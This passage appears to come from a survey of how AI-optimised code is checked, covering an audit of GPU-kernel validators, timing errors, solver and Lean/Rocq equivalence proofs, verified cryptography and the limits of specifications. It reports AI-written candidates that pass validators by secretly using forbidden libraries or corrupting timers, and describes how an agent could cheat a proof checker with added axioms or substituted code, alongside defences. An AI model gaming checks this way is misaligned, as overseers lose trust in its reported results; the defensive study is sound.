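- Semantic correctness: the output must match the original's on 16 stress tests. The researchers set the tolerance for each input by running the original at two levels of precision and measuring the difference.
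- Implementation integrity: the candidate must not hand its main work to a forbidden library. The audit replaces the result of a suspected library call with random noise. If the final output changes, the candidate was using that result.
- Measurement integrity: the reported time must include all the work needed to produce the output.

The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and was inconclusive for 147. Among the candidates that a validator accepted and the audit either passed or failed, 51.7% to 66.9% failed, depending on the validator. The validators rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the candidates that passed the audit. In a separate trial of 232 tasks with five candidates each, each validator delivered one accepted candidate per task, if it had accepted any. Human reviewers labelled the delivered candidates without knowing which validator had chosen them.

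| Validator | Accepted candidates that failed the audit | Good candidates rejected | Tasks with a delivery, of 232 | Deliveries that people judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 56.4% | 8.7% | 93 | 15.1% |
| KernelBench | 65.8% | 9.9% | 183 | 35.0% |
| KernelGYM | 66.9% | 5.2% | 210 | 34.8% |
| robust-kbench | 63.7% | 12.2% | 173 | 40.5% |
| DeepReinforce | 62.6% | 6.4% | 171 | 30.4% |
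| MusaCoder | 51.7% | 8.1% | 167 | 29.9% |
| The audit as a gate | – | – | 62 | 1.6–3.2% |

The failure rates include 60 controls that the researchers built to call a library on purpose, 56 of which failed the audit. These controls and eight handwritten kernels do not explain the result, because the rates still range from 49.7% to 63.8% without them. The ban on libraries matters more. For the two largest collections, the ban was partly the researchers' own policy, because the original instructions did not forbid all library use. With the same exclusions, the audit found evidence of forbidden library use in 43.2% to 57.7% of accepted candidates, and evidence of wrong output in only 5.2% to 11.0%. The second range is more relevant to someone who cares only about results.

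As an outside check on the audit, two people examined each of 120 candidates and its behaviour when rerun, without seeing the decisions of the audit or the validators. A third person settled the 29 cases on which they disagreed. After weighting the sample to represent all 716 candidates, Li and colleagues estimate that the audit failed 96% of the defective candidates it could decide, but passed only 63% of the sound ones. Much of the disagreement between the audit and the reviewers comes from their different rules, since the reviewers allowed library calls that the program openly declared. For example, the audit failed a handwritten kernel that spent 99.6% of its GPU time in library code, but both reviewers called it clean because it was described as leaving the matrix multiplications unchanged. Even under the reviewers' more lenient rules, an estimated 44.2% to 51.6% of the accepted candidates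 in the two largest collections were defective.

The last row of the table shows the effect of the audit's strictness. The audit delivered a candidate for only 62 tasks. Reviewers judged 60 of these clean and one unsafe, and one had no label, which is why the unsafe share is a range. KernelGYM delivered 210, of which 73 were unsafe and 137 were not. The audit therefore avoided nearly all the unsafe candidates but also lost more than half of the usable ones. When it withheld a candidate, it had usually found no fault but lacked the evidence to decide, as it did for 789 of the 1,160 candidates. Some of these undecided candidates need a person or a better tool to check them. It would be wrong to treat them as safe, since people found defects in 8 of 19 undecided candidates in the blind review.

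In this trial, when the six validators delivered their fastest accepted candidate instead of the first, the share that the audit labelled unsafe fell by about one to three percentage points for every validator. The argument that selecting for speed favours unsafe candidates predicts a rise instead. But there were only five candidates per task, and a speedup counted only if it passed checks on the timing. A search through thousands of candidates with a naive timer gives unsafe candidates far more chances to pass the tests and be selected.

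### Errors in measuring speed

Two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time. The processor may change its clock speed as it warms up, other programs may compete for it, and data that one run leaves in the cache may speed up the next. Li and colleagues tested for this by timing two copies of the original program against each other, which should give a ratio of 1. They ran this test on the tasks of 577 candidates and withheld the speedup in 394 cases. In 285 of these, the original program's timings varied too much. In another 82, the confidence interval for the ratio excluded 1, so identical code appeared to differ in speed.

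Paired trials reduce this kind of error by alternating the two programs. Suppose a processor is slowing down steadily, so that each run takes d longer than the one before. If the order is A, A, B, B, the delays are 0, d, 2d and 3d. Program A gets a total delay of d and program B gets 5d, which makes B look slower. In the order A, B, B, A, both get 3d and the drift cancels out. Li and colleagues used this order and its reverse. The method cannot remove sudden disturbances. They also caution that it does not guarantee an unbiased result on their machine, which had other users and a clock speed that could change.

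Other researchers try to remove the causes of unreliable timings. Lin and colleagues fix the graphics processor's clock speed in SOL-ExecBench, clear its cache before every timed run, and average three trials of 50 runs. Tehrani and colleagues drop training tasks that take less than a millisecond, because noise and the time needed to start a kernel dominate such short timings.

Selection exaggerates a candidate's speed as well as its correctness. If 100 candidates are all exactly as fast as the original, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of them will appear about 5% faster on average. Timing the winner again with fresh measurements removes this bias. Retiming does not help if the candidate corrupts the timer, because the new measurements will be corrupted too.

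A physical limit can expose some of those. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do a task:

shortest time = max(arithmetic operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

NVIDIA's B200 processor can move 8 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, so a kernel that must move 8 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond. If it seems to finish in a tenth of that, either it skipped most of the work or the timer didn't measure it. Lin and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating, because the calculation ignores the values in the data and the kernel may have found a legitimate shortcut. This check also can't detect a kernel that cheats to achieve a believable 20% gain.

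Even a real speedup may shrink when the optimised code runs inside a full application. In Ye and colleagues' study, 92 rewritten functions ran an average of 1.86 times as fast as the originals when timed alone. The applications that contained them ran only 1.12 times as fast, and 4 of the 51 application scenarios did not improve.

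## How a machine proves two programs equivalent

To show that two programs agree on every input, not just the tested ones, a tool has to analyse their code. A solver does this automatically by searching for an input on which the programs differ. A proof assistant checks a proof that no such input exists, but a person or an AI agent has to write that proof.

### Asking a solver for a difference

A solver works on formulas, so the checking tool first translates both programs into formulas. Take the weather-station map again. Let p be true if the map already holds station k, let m be the value stored there, and let v be the new reading. If k is missing, the candidate's square brackets insert a 0, so it compares v with 0. The two programs then store these values:

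```
original  = if p then min(v, m) else v
candidate = if p then min(v, m) else min(v, 0)
```

The solver searches for values of p, m and v that make "original ≠ candidate" true. It can check the two values of p separately. If p is true, both lines give min(v, m), so they cannot differ. If p is false, m has no effect, and the original gives v while the candidate gives min(v, 0). These differ for every v above zero, so the solver returns one such case, for example p = false and v = 5, which represents a missing key with a positive first reading. An engineer can run both programs on this counterexample and see the original store 5 and the candidate store 0.

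The solver handles many inputs at once. With 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁵ combinations of p, m and v, and testing them one at a time, at a billion a second, would take more than a thousand years. Splitting on p dealt with half of them in one step.

Suppose the program loads every station into the map when it starts, so that k is never missing. The engineer adds the condition p = true, and the solver reports that no values satisfy the formula. This proves that the two programs store the same number for every m and v. The proof covers only what the formulas describe, which excludes running time, memory use, and any other part of the program that might change the map between two lookups.

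### Checking a compiler's output instead of the compiler

Leroy proved the CompCert compiler correct once, for every program it might compile. Translation validation instead checks each result of a compiler, by comparing the program before and after a transformation. The check does not depend on how the optimiser works, so it can also be used on output from a search program or a language model. But it must run again for every result, and it may fail to reach an answer.

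Alive2, the leading translation validator for LLVM, works on LLVM's intermediate representation, a simplified language between the source code and the processor's instructions. *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) explains that Alive2 translates both versions of a function into formulas and passes them to the solver Z3. Alive2 checks refinement rather than equality, so Z3 looks for an input that lets the new version do something the old version could not.

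*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) describes three limits of this approach:

- Alive2 handles a loop by unrolling it, which means replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. If it makes eight copies, it cannot detect a fault that first appears on the ninth pass.
- Alive2 checks numbers of a fixed width. For example, replacing x with "x AND 255" changes nothing if x has 8 bits, but it turns 256 into 0 if x has 16. This matters to someone checking a general compiler rule, and much less to someone checking one candidate whose number widths are already fixed.
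- The formulas grow with the program, and the solver may run out of time or memory.

### What Alive2 could decide about AI-written loops

Taneja and colleagues used Alive2 to check code from GPT-4. They gave the model 149 short C loops from a standard benchmark and asked for vectorised versions, which process eight numbers with one instruction where the original processes one. They first tested each version on arrays of random numbers, generating up to 100 versions of a loop to find one that passed. At least one version passed for 125 of the loops. The researchers then checked the passing versions with Alive2, and when it could not reach a result, they simplified the problem and ran it again.

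| Check | Loops checked | Proved equivalent | Shown to differ | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on random arrays | 149 | – | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 with its own unrolling | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2 after unrolling the C code | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2 on one array position at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

In total, Alive2 proved 57 of the 149 rewrites equivalent, or 38.2%. Ye and colleagues cite this percentage as a limit of solver-based checking, but the unproved rewrites include 61 that the tests or Alive2 showed to be wrong, which a validator should reject. Only 31 loops, or 21%, remained undecided.

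The causes of undecided results here included timeouts, lack of memory, and vector instructions that Alive2 had no formulas for, so an undecided result is not evidence of a fault. Rejecting everything undecided after the first run would have discarded 82 rewrites. Asking the simpler questions later showed that 31 of those were equivalent and 20 were wrong. A cautious team may still decline to deploy an undecided candidate, but it should count some of these refusals as false rejections.

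The results also confirm how weak the tests were. Alive2 showed that 37 of the 125 rewrites that passed them were wrong. In one case, the original loop read an element of the array c only when the matching element of b was zero or negative. The rewrite read eight elements of c every time and discarded the ones it did not need. Reading an element that the original never reads may be undefined, so the rewrite is not a refinement of the original. The tests missed this because they had filled every array with valid numbers, so the extra reads did no visible harm.

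The proofs depend on conditions that the researchers added, including that arrays do not overlap in memory. For example, a loop might set a[i] = b[i] + 1 when b starts one place before a, so that b[1] and a[0] are the same place. If memory holds 10, 0, 0, 0, the original loop writes 11, reads it back on the next pass and writes 12, and finally leaves 10, 11, 12, 13 in memory. The vectorised version reads all its inputs before writing any results, and leaves 10, 11, 1, 1. Alive2 found this counterexample, and the researchers excluded it by specifying in Alive2 that the arrays were separate. That is reasonable if callers never pass overlapping arrays, but someone has to know that this is the case.

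The researchers also assumed that the number of passes was a multiple of the vector width, and checked only one pass of each vectorised loop. In one benchmark loop, a multiplier grows by 2 on every pass, so a vectorised version holds 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, and adds 16 to each before the next group of eight. If a rewrite added 14 by mistake, the first eight results would still be right, so a check limited to them would miss the error, but a test on an array of sixteen numbers would catch it. Tests are still useful after a bounded proof because they can easily run past the bound.

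### Proofs written for a proof assistant

A proof assistant can cover loops of any length because it accepts proof by induction. For example, it can prove that a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n gives the same result as the formula n(n + 1)/2. For n = 0, both give 0. If they agree for some n, the loop for n + 1 adds one more number and gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the formula's value for n + 1. The two therefore agree for every n, and the proof doesn't require a bound on the number of iterations.

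The drawback is that someone has to find the proof. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The writer starts from the statement to be proved and applies tactics, commands that reduce it to simpler statements, until none are left. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. A bad attempt wastes time but cannot make the kernel accept a false statement, whether an expert or a language model wrote it.

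Writing such proofs by hand is slow. Tu and colleagues cite 22 person-years for the seL4 operating-system kernel and 6 for the CompCert compiler, whose proofs were eight times as long as its code. They built an AI agent, AutoRocq, that writes proofs and revises them when Rocq reports an error. In one example it made 59 attempts at individual steps, 48 of which failed, and finished in under three minutes. It proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas (statements proved on the way to a larger one) but only 30.9% of lemmas taken from programs.

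Ye and colleagues require an agent to find both a faster function f′ and a Lean proof that f = f′. If the proof fails, the rewrite may be wrong or the proof may just be incomplete, the same uncertainty that a solver's timeout leaves. But the agent can also change the program to make the proof easier.

### A rewrite and the lemma behind it

One example program finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the largest number of elements that can be kept, in their original order, so that each is greater than the one before. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, the longest such subsequence is 1, 2, 5, so the answer is 3.

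The original program is a recursive function, helper(list, prev), where prev is the last element kept, or "none" at the start. At each element x, it tries skipping x and, if x is greater than prev, also tries keeping it. It returns the better of the two results. On an increasing list of 30 elements, it can always either skip or keep the next element, so it explores 2³⁰ branches, about a billion.

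The agent's version works backwards through the list and builds a table. Each entry records an element and the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts at that element. That length is 1 plus the largest length among later entries with a greater element.

| Element, from the end | Greater elements after it | Length recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
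| 3 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The answer is the largest length in the table. For 30 elements, the program looks up 465 entries instead of exploring a billion branches. On the researchers' 261 timing inputs, the total time fell from 1.424 seconds to about 0.3 milliseconds, which is about 4,468 times faster.

The two programs have almost no intermediate steps in common, which is what makes the proof hard. Let query(table, prev) be the largest length among the entries whose element is greater than prev, or among all entries if prev is "none". The theorem requires only that query and helper agree when prev is "none". The agent proved a more general lemma:

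for every list and every prev: query(table(list), prev) = helper(list, prev)

For an empty list, both sides are 0. Otherwise the list is an element x followed by a rest, and the induction may assume that the lemma holds for the rest with any prev. There are then two cases:

- If x may be kept, helper returns the larger of 1 + helper(rest, x) and helper(rest, prev). The query returns the larger of x's own entry, which is 1 + query(table(rest), x), and query(table(rest), prev). By assumption, these pairs are equal.
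- If x is too small to keep, both programs ignore it and continue with the rest and the same prev.

The assumption must cover every prev because keeping x changes prev from "none" to x, and an assumption that covered only "none" would not apply to the next step. The finished proof takes a few dozen lines and covers lists of any length.

An agent could try to exploit a proof checker, as it might a test. It could weaken the original function, add an axiom that declares the two functions equal, or prove a definition equivalent while attaching different compiled code to it. Ye and colleagues therefore copy each submission into a fresh environment where the original is unchanged byte for byte. They allow only Lean's three standard axioms, forbid substituted code, and reject proof steps that rely on running compiled code instead of on Lean's kernel.

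### How much faster the proved programs were

Ye and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, running as an agent in the coding tool Codex. It produced faster versions with accepted proofs for 156 of 189 short Lean functions from the Verina benchmark. The median speedup was 1.117 times, counting functions that did not improve as 1, and only 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The geometric mean was higher, at 1.851 times, because a few functions became very much faster.

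The benchmark's functions were favourable targets because they were written for correctness more than speed and mostly use simple lists. The agent also chose its own rewrites and could avoid any it could not prove, so 156 out of 189 does not measure how often it could prove an optimisation someone else had chosen.

Inaccurate timing could also produce an apparent gain of 11.7%. Ye and colleagues note that in an earlier benchmark, PIE, identical programs appeared to differ in speed by an average factor of 1.12. To guard against this, they ran nine paired trials per function and alternated the order. The equality proof does not help here because it does not cover speed.

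In 17 complete applications, the agent chose the functions itself and produced 92 proved rewrites, with a median speedup of 1.402 times. The applications as a whole ran only 1.120 times as fast. One original function removed duplicate titles by searching and rebuilding its list before each insertion. The rewrite goes through the titles once, from the end, and records those it has seen. The order is easy to get wrong because the original keeps the last entry under each title, not the first, but the proof establishes that the rewrite does the same.

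These applications were Lean translations, or ports, that agents had made of programs written in C, C++, Go and Rust. No proof connects a port to its original. Hidden tests compared the ports' behaviour with that of the originals, and the ports passed 16,345 of 18,642 tests, or 87.68%. That figure covers all 40 ports, of which the researchers optimised 17. Pass rates varied widely, and the port of the file archiver 7zip passed only 62.74% of its tests. Each optimised port has a proof that it matches the unoptimised port, including any mistakes the unoptimised port contains.

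The ports were also slow. After optimisation, the median application scenario ran at 0.16 times the speed of the original program, and only 3 of the 51 scenarios beat the original. The study shows that an agent can find substantial rewrites and prove them correct, which used to take experts years. Applying this to software in use requires a proof about code that runs at full speed. Ye and colleagues suggest using Aeneas, a tool that translates part of the Rust language into Lean. An agent could optimise a Rust function, prove that the Lean translations of the original and optimised versions are equal, and deploy the optimised Rust, provided that people trust the translation.

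### Cryptographic code with proofs in production

Cryptography already uses proved optimisation in production. Its core routines are short and rarely change, and vast numbers of connections depend on them. Amazon Web Services (2024) puts TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, at 50 million requests a second. At that rate, a fault affecting one request in a billion would occur about every twenty seconds. Programmers have traditionally written the fastest versions by hand in assembly language, where each line is one processor instruction. Kuepper (2023), in the talk *CryptOpt*, quotes the cryptographer Thomas Pornin, who said of bugs in one such program that "being super careful" had failed as a method.

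*CryptOpt*, the paper by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues behind the talk of the same name, replaces the careful programmer with a random search and a checker. The search starts from a correct assembly program and makes one change at a time, either using a different instruction for an operation or moving an operation. It times both versions on the real processor and keeps the faster one. When the search ends, the checker runs the original and the result on symbols instead of numbers, which gives each output as an expression in the inputs. It then rewrites the expressions into a standard form, so that a + b and b + a become the same, and compares them. The researchers proved the checker correct in Coq, so a bug in the search cannot make it accept a wrong program.

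This method handles functions of hundreds of instructions, whereas Massalin's superoptimiser stopped at about a dozen. It can do so because it does not guarantee the shortest program and these functions contain no branches or loops. Across nine variants of the arithmetic and eight types of processor, the proved code ran on average 1.42 times as fast as GCC's output and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's. The search also produced code 5% faster than the hand-optimised assembly in a Bitcoin library, but the checker did not yet support that code, so its equivalence was not proved.

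CryptOpt takes its input from Fiat Cryptography, a system that generates arithmetic code together with a Coq proof. Kuepper and colleagues report that all major web browsers had already adopted Fiat Cryptography for small parts of their TLS software. According to the CryptOpt project page, the Fiat Cryptography project now includes the faster assembly too, but this does not show that the browsers use it.

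Amazon's s2n-bignum library, which performs arithmetic on very large integers, combines proofs with a different optimiser, SLOTHY. Abdulrahman, Becker and colleagues (2024), who built SLOTHY, say it turns three decisions into one set of constraints: which register holds each value, in what order the instructions run, and how far successive passes of a loop can overlap. A solver then finds an arrangement that keeps the processor busy. The resulting code is fast but hard to read, since it may interleave instructions from several unrelated calculations.

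Proving such code correct directly would be difficult. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, instead start with a plainer version of each routine and proceed in two steps:

1. They prove that the plain version computes the right mathematical result.
2. They prove that the optimised version is equivalent to the plain one, and the proof of correctness then carries over.

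If an optimiser works in stages, researchers can prove that the program after each stage is equivalent to the one before it, then chain the proofs together. One team did this for 15 pairs of routines in the proof assistant HOL Light, using 19,000 lines of proof. The optimisations raised the throughput of the basic arithmetic by up to 38%.

The s2n-bignum proofs apply directly to machine code. According to AWS Labs' *s2n-bignum* documentation, the proof script contains the routine's instructions as numbers, and the tool compares them with the file that the build produces. No compiler processes the code after the proof, so none can turn mask arithmetic back into a branch on a secret bit, as Clang did with ML-KEM.

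That documentation describes constant-time behaviour as a discipline that programmers follow and the proofs do not check. Mazzucato and colleagues then showed how to prove it. They added a list of every branch and memory access to the machine model and proved that the list does not depend on secrets. For a routine of 1,033 instructions, this lengthened the proof from 2,303 lines to 2,633.

Amazon has since extended the approach to ML-KEM. In *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, Kostic, Becker and colleagues report that their version runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier ones on Amazon's Graviton processors. It uses assembly optimised by SLOTHY and proved correct in HOL Light. The proofs rerun automatically whenever the code changes. AI systems help restructure the code, using failed proofs as feedback on what to repair.

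### What people still do

Much of the human work is stating what to prove. For one multiplication routine in s2n-bignum, the specification requires that the output equal x·y modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and lists the registers and memory that the routine may change. It also assumes certain processor settings, which whoever deploys the library has to ensure.

People must also choose what an equivalence proof compares. Two assembly programs almost never leave the whole machine in the same state, so Mazzucato and colleagues define by hand, for each pair, which registers and memory locations must agree. The result must match, but temporary values that no later code reads may differ. If someone left an output off the list, the proof could succeed even though that output was wrong. People also tell the proof tools which parts of the two programs correspond, but a mistake there only makes the proof fail.

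AI now does some of the proof writing. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in slides for the talk on ML-KEM, describe how engineers wrote all its HOL Light proofs by hand and then turned to ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code for one algorithm, the proof of that code, and the corresponding ML-DSA code, and asked for the missing proof. Claude wrote a draft, and Kostic debugged it with Claude's help. Proving two algorithms this way took two weeks. For a harder one, whose ML-KEM proof had needed 2,800 lines for 150 lines of code, they let Claude run HOL Light directly, and the work took a week with a person still steering. In both cases Claude had a similar human-written proof to follow. As of May 2026, using AI to write proofs without such an example was still only planned.

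The proofs also do not cover everything around the assembly. The C code that calls it has 191 machine-checked proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA, but these show that the code uses memory and data types safely, not that it computes the right answer. Amazon Web Services says it was already using code review, unit tests and fuzzing, among other methods, when it added proofs. A fault can also enter through code that has no proof at all. Symbolic Software (2026) reports such a fault in a fallback routine in another ML-DSA library. Kostic and Chapman leave three questions to human judgement: whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the formal models match the real systems, and whether the proof tools are sound.

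## What a proof leaves for people to judge

A machine-checked proof can show that a program meets its specification, which engineers call verification. Validation means judging whether the specification describes what people wanted, and a proof checker cannot do this. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the difference between verification and validation is easy to see in a real theorem.

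lean-zip is a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. The blog post kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of its main theorems, which in simplified form is:

for all data under 1 gigabyte, at every compression level: decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is what most people want from a compression library, but two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. lean-zip has further proofs about the compressed format, which would not hold for such functions. Someone who had only this theorem to approve would have to notice what was missing. The theorem also doesn't cover files that the library did not compress itself, including files that an attacker has made.

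### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the program people run. It doesn't include the proof's author. The table lists what it includes for a Lean proof and for a solver check such as Alive2's.

| What must be right | Lean proof | Solver check |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Lean's kernel | The solver, when it reports that no difference exists |
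| The statement | The theorem and every definition it uses | The formula that expresses "these programs differ" |
| The assumptions | Axioms and conditions on the input | Added conditions, such as separate arrays, and any limit on loop passes |
| The model | The Lean definitions that represent the program or machine | The tool's translation of instructions into formulas |
| The route to the running program | Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system and the hardware | The later stages of the compiler, the operating system and the hardware |

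When a solver reports that two programs differ, an engineer can confirm this by running both on the counterexample. A report of no difference requires more trust, because there is nothing to run and a bug in the solver or the translation could make a faulty optimisation look correct. Lean's kernel is easier to double-check because it is small and, as Hickey (2026) points out in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, programmers have written independent versions of it.

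Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that engineers can reuse the checker and the machine model, which are part of the trusted base, but need a new statement for each program. Leip's team at the security company Zellic proves properties of the finished machine code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. In October 2026 the team published a proof that covers a whole run of a Linux program on an x86 processor, from the moment the system starts it until it exits.

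The theorem applies only if the processor matches the one in the team's test machine, the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. Few people would guess from the phrase "end to end" that the theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before it reaches its own first instruction. It specifies how a run must end only if the run gets past that point.

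When a proof is about a copy of the program, people also have to trust that the copy matches the original. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote 4,071 functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, line by line in Lean. One of these functions calculates how many numbers a range contains. The original C version stops if the step between numbers is 0. The Lean version returns 0 instead, and according to a comment, every proof assumes the step is not 0.

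The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. Testing and review have the same weaknesses here that a proof is supposed to improve on, but they only have to establish that the copy is faithful. The proof can then cover inputs that nobody tested. The work also led to 418 bug reports about CPython, about 55 of which describe ways to crash it or corrupt its memory from ordinary Python code.

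### Where the faults were in verified software

The lean-zip post describes an April 2026 test of how well such proofs hold up. A Claude agent attacked a version of lean-zip with the theorems and documentation removed, so that nothing revealed that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105.8 million runs, and found two faults, both outside what the proofs covered.

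One was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but may read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of the file into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares an enormous size can trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time.

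The other fault was in lean-zip's own archive reader, which reads the size declared in the ZIP file and requests that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. If the declared size is too large, the program runs out of memory and crashes. The agents that wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about this module.

kirancodes.me reads the absence of memory faults in the rest of the code as a remarkable success for verification. It is good evidence that the code is safe to run, but weaker evidence for the value of the theorems. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language rules prevent many of those whether or not anyone proves a theorem.

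The post compares its result with a 2011 study by Yang and colleagues, who tested C compilers on random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations but some in its front end, which first reads the source code and had no proof at the time. In both cases the faults lay where proved code met unproved code, which suggests that testers should concentrate there.

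An equivalence proof would not have exposed the runtime fault, because the theorem f = f′ assumes that the runtime works. If the original and the optimised program both request memory from the runtime, both fail in the same way. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". For lean-zip, the phrase covered the compression code but not the module that opens the archive.

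### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

The largest recent project of this kind shows how much a proof's meaning depends on its statement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs fill about 180 million lines. A typical program has 18,000 instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read or needs to read these proofs, because the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq has checked them.

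What people do need to read is the property. All these libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to one part of the library and fail if it crashes. The project turned each test into a theorem, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes in enough detail to write out:

for every input b under 64 MB: the test program, run on b in the modelled machine, exits normally

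"Normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and that stops the program if it is false. The modelled machine has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. The test program runs as a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and contains all its library code. Claude proved 239 such theorems.

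A fuzzer tries some of these inputs and the theorem covers all of them, so this is a large advance on the tests. The theorem still leaves a good deal out:

- An image library that decoded every picture as a black rectangle would satisfy it, unless an assertion happened to check the colours.
- Functions that the fuzz test never calls are not covered.
- A 32-bit length counter wraps round to 0 at 4 gigabytes, and a fault that needs a file of that size lies far beyond the 64 MB bound.
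- Faults that depend on several threads, on libraries loaded while the program runs, or on the quirks of real hardware are outside the model.

Different people chose different parts of this property. The people who wrote the fuzz tests decided which functions to call and which assertions to include, probably without expecting anyone to prove anything. Anthropic and Theorem chose the size limit and the machine. Reusing existing tests saved people from writing 239 specifications, but anything the tests neglected is also missing from the theorems.

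The choice of machine matters especially for optimised code. Leip quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard library, glibc. The RISC-V programs compare two pieces of text using a routine of 14 instructions with 4 branches. On Leip's test machine, glibc selects a hand-optimised version of this routine, with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. An optimisation fault would be in the long version, and a proof about the short one gives no evidence about it.

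Claude also found and patched bugs during the work. OpenNET reports hundreds of them, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where a library needed a patch, the theorem holds for the patched code, so only people who install the patch benefit from it.

Stronger properties can be proved where someone has already written down what a program should do. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof did not show whether the description itself was right, so the researchers checked that by differential testing, running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs on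 which they differed were all known edge cases.

### The argument for reading only the specification

Checking a specification is still less work than checking a program, if the specification is short. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Hickey develops this into a full proposal, in which engineers stop reading code altogether. The argument has three premises:

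1. The specification is much shorter than the code.
2. People can judge whether it describes what they want.
3. The proof shows that the code meets it, however complicated the code is.

If all three hold, a person can learn everything that matters about the program's behaviour from the specification, and reading the code only adds work. Hickey contrasts a 25-line specification with 5,000 lines of generated code and guesses that engineers would save more than 90% of their review effort, a figure Hickey plans to test. But when an agent had to specify and verify its own code for five Rust components, the measured cost rose every time, by up to 2.9 times.

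The faults in Lean's runtime and lean-zip's archive reader show that the premise about proof holds only for the code that the proof covers, and only if the trusted base is correct. Engineers still have to test the rest. Hickey accepts this and proposes keeping the unproved parts small, having people audit them, and monitoring them while they run.

Length is harder to measure than it looks, because a theorem depends on the definitions it uses. Hickey's main example is a router, a program that here forwards a message only if its sender has permission for the message's topic. In simplified form, its access rule is:

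if route(p, b) forwards message b for user p, then the topic of b is on p's list

The rule takes one line, but it relies on a separate definition of "the topic of b" as the number that starts at byte 8 of the message. The sender's number starts at byte 4. If someone typed 4 instead of 8 in that definition, the rule would look the same, but the router would compare senders with a list of topics. A prover could still succeed if the code used the same wrong definition.

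Readers also have to check the definitions, and this can take longer than anything else. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing and auditing the definitions and theorem statements was the main human bottleneck in formalising a paper in Lean. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until a person could follow them. This is one team's experience, but it concerns the same task that the proposal leaves to people.

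The original program serves as the specification for the optimised one, so the statement to be proved can be as short as f = f′, and its length is hardly a problem. Any extra condition still needs the same care as a new specification.

### How accurately people judge specifications

Researchers have rarely tested the assumption that people can judge a specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers claiming that people could interpret specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. None had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors. Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

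The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Each specification constrained blue's movements, and it was valid only if every plan that obeyed it won the game. A made-up example shows the difficulty:

G[0,10](blue is not next to red) and F[0,20](blue is home with the flag)

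G means "at every moment in this period" and F means "at some moment in it". The specification seems to require that blue bring back the flag and stay away from red, but the rule about red applies only until time 10. A plan in which blue runs into red at time 15 may still obey that rule.

Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback. For each of 30 cases, they then chose one of three answers: the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would lose. They earned money for each correct answer. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

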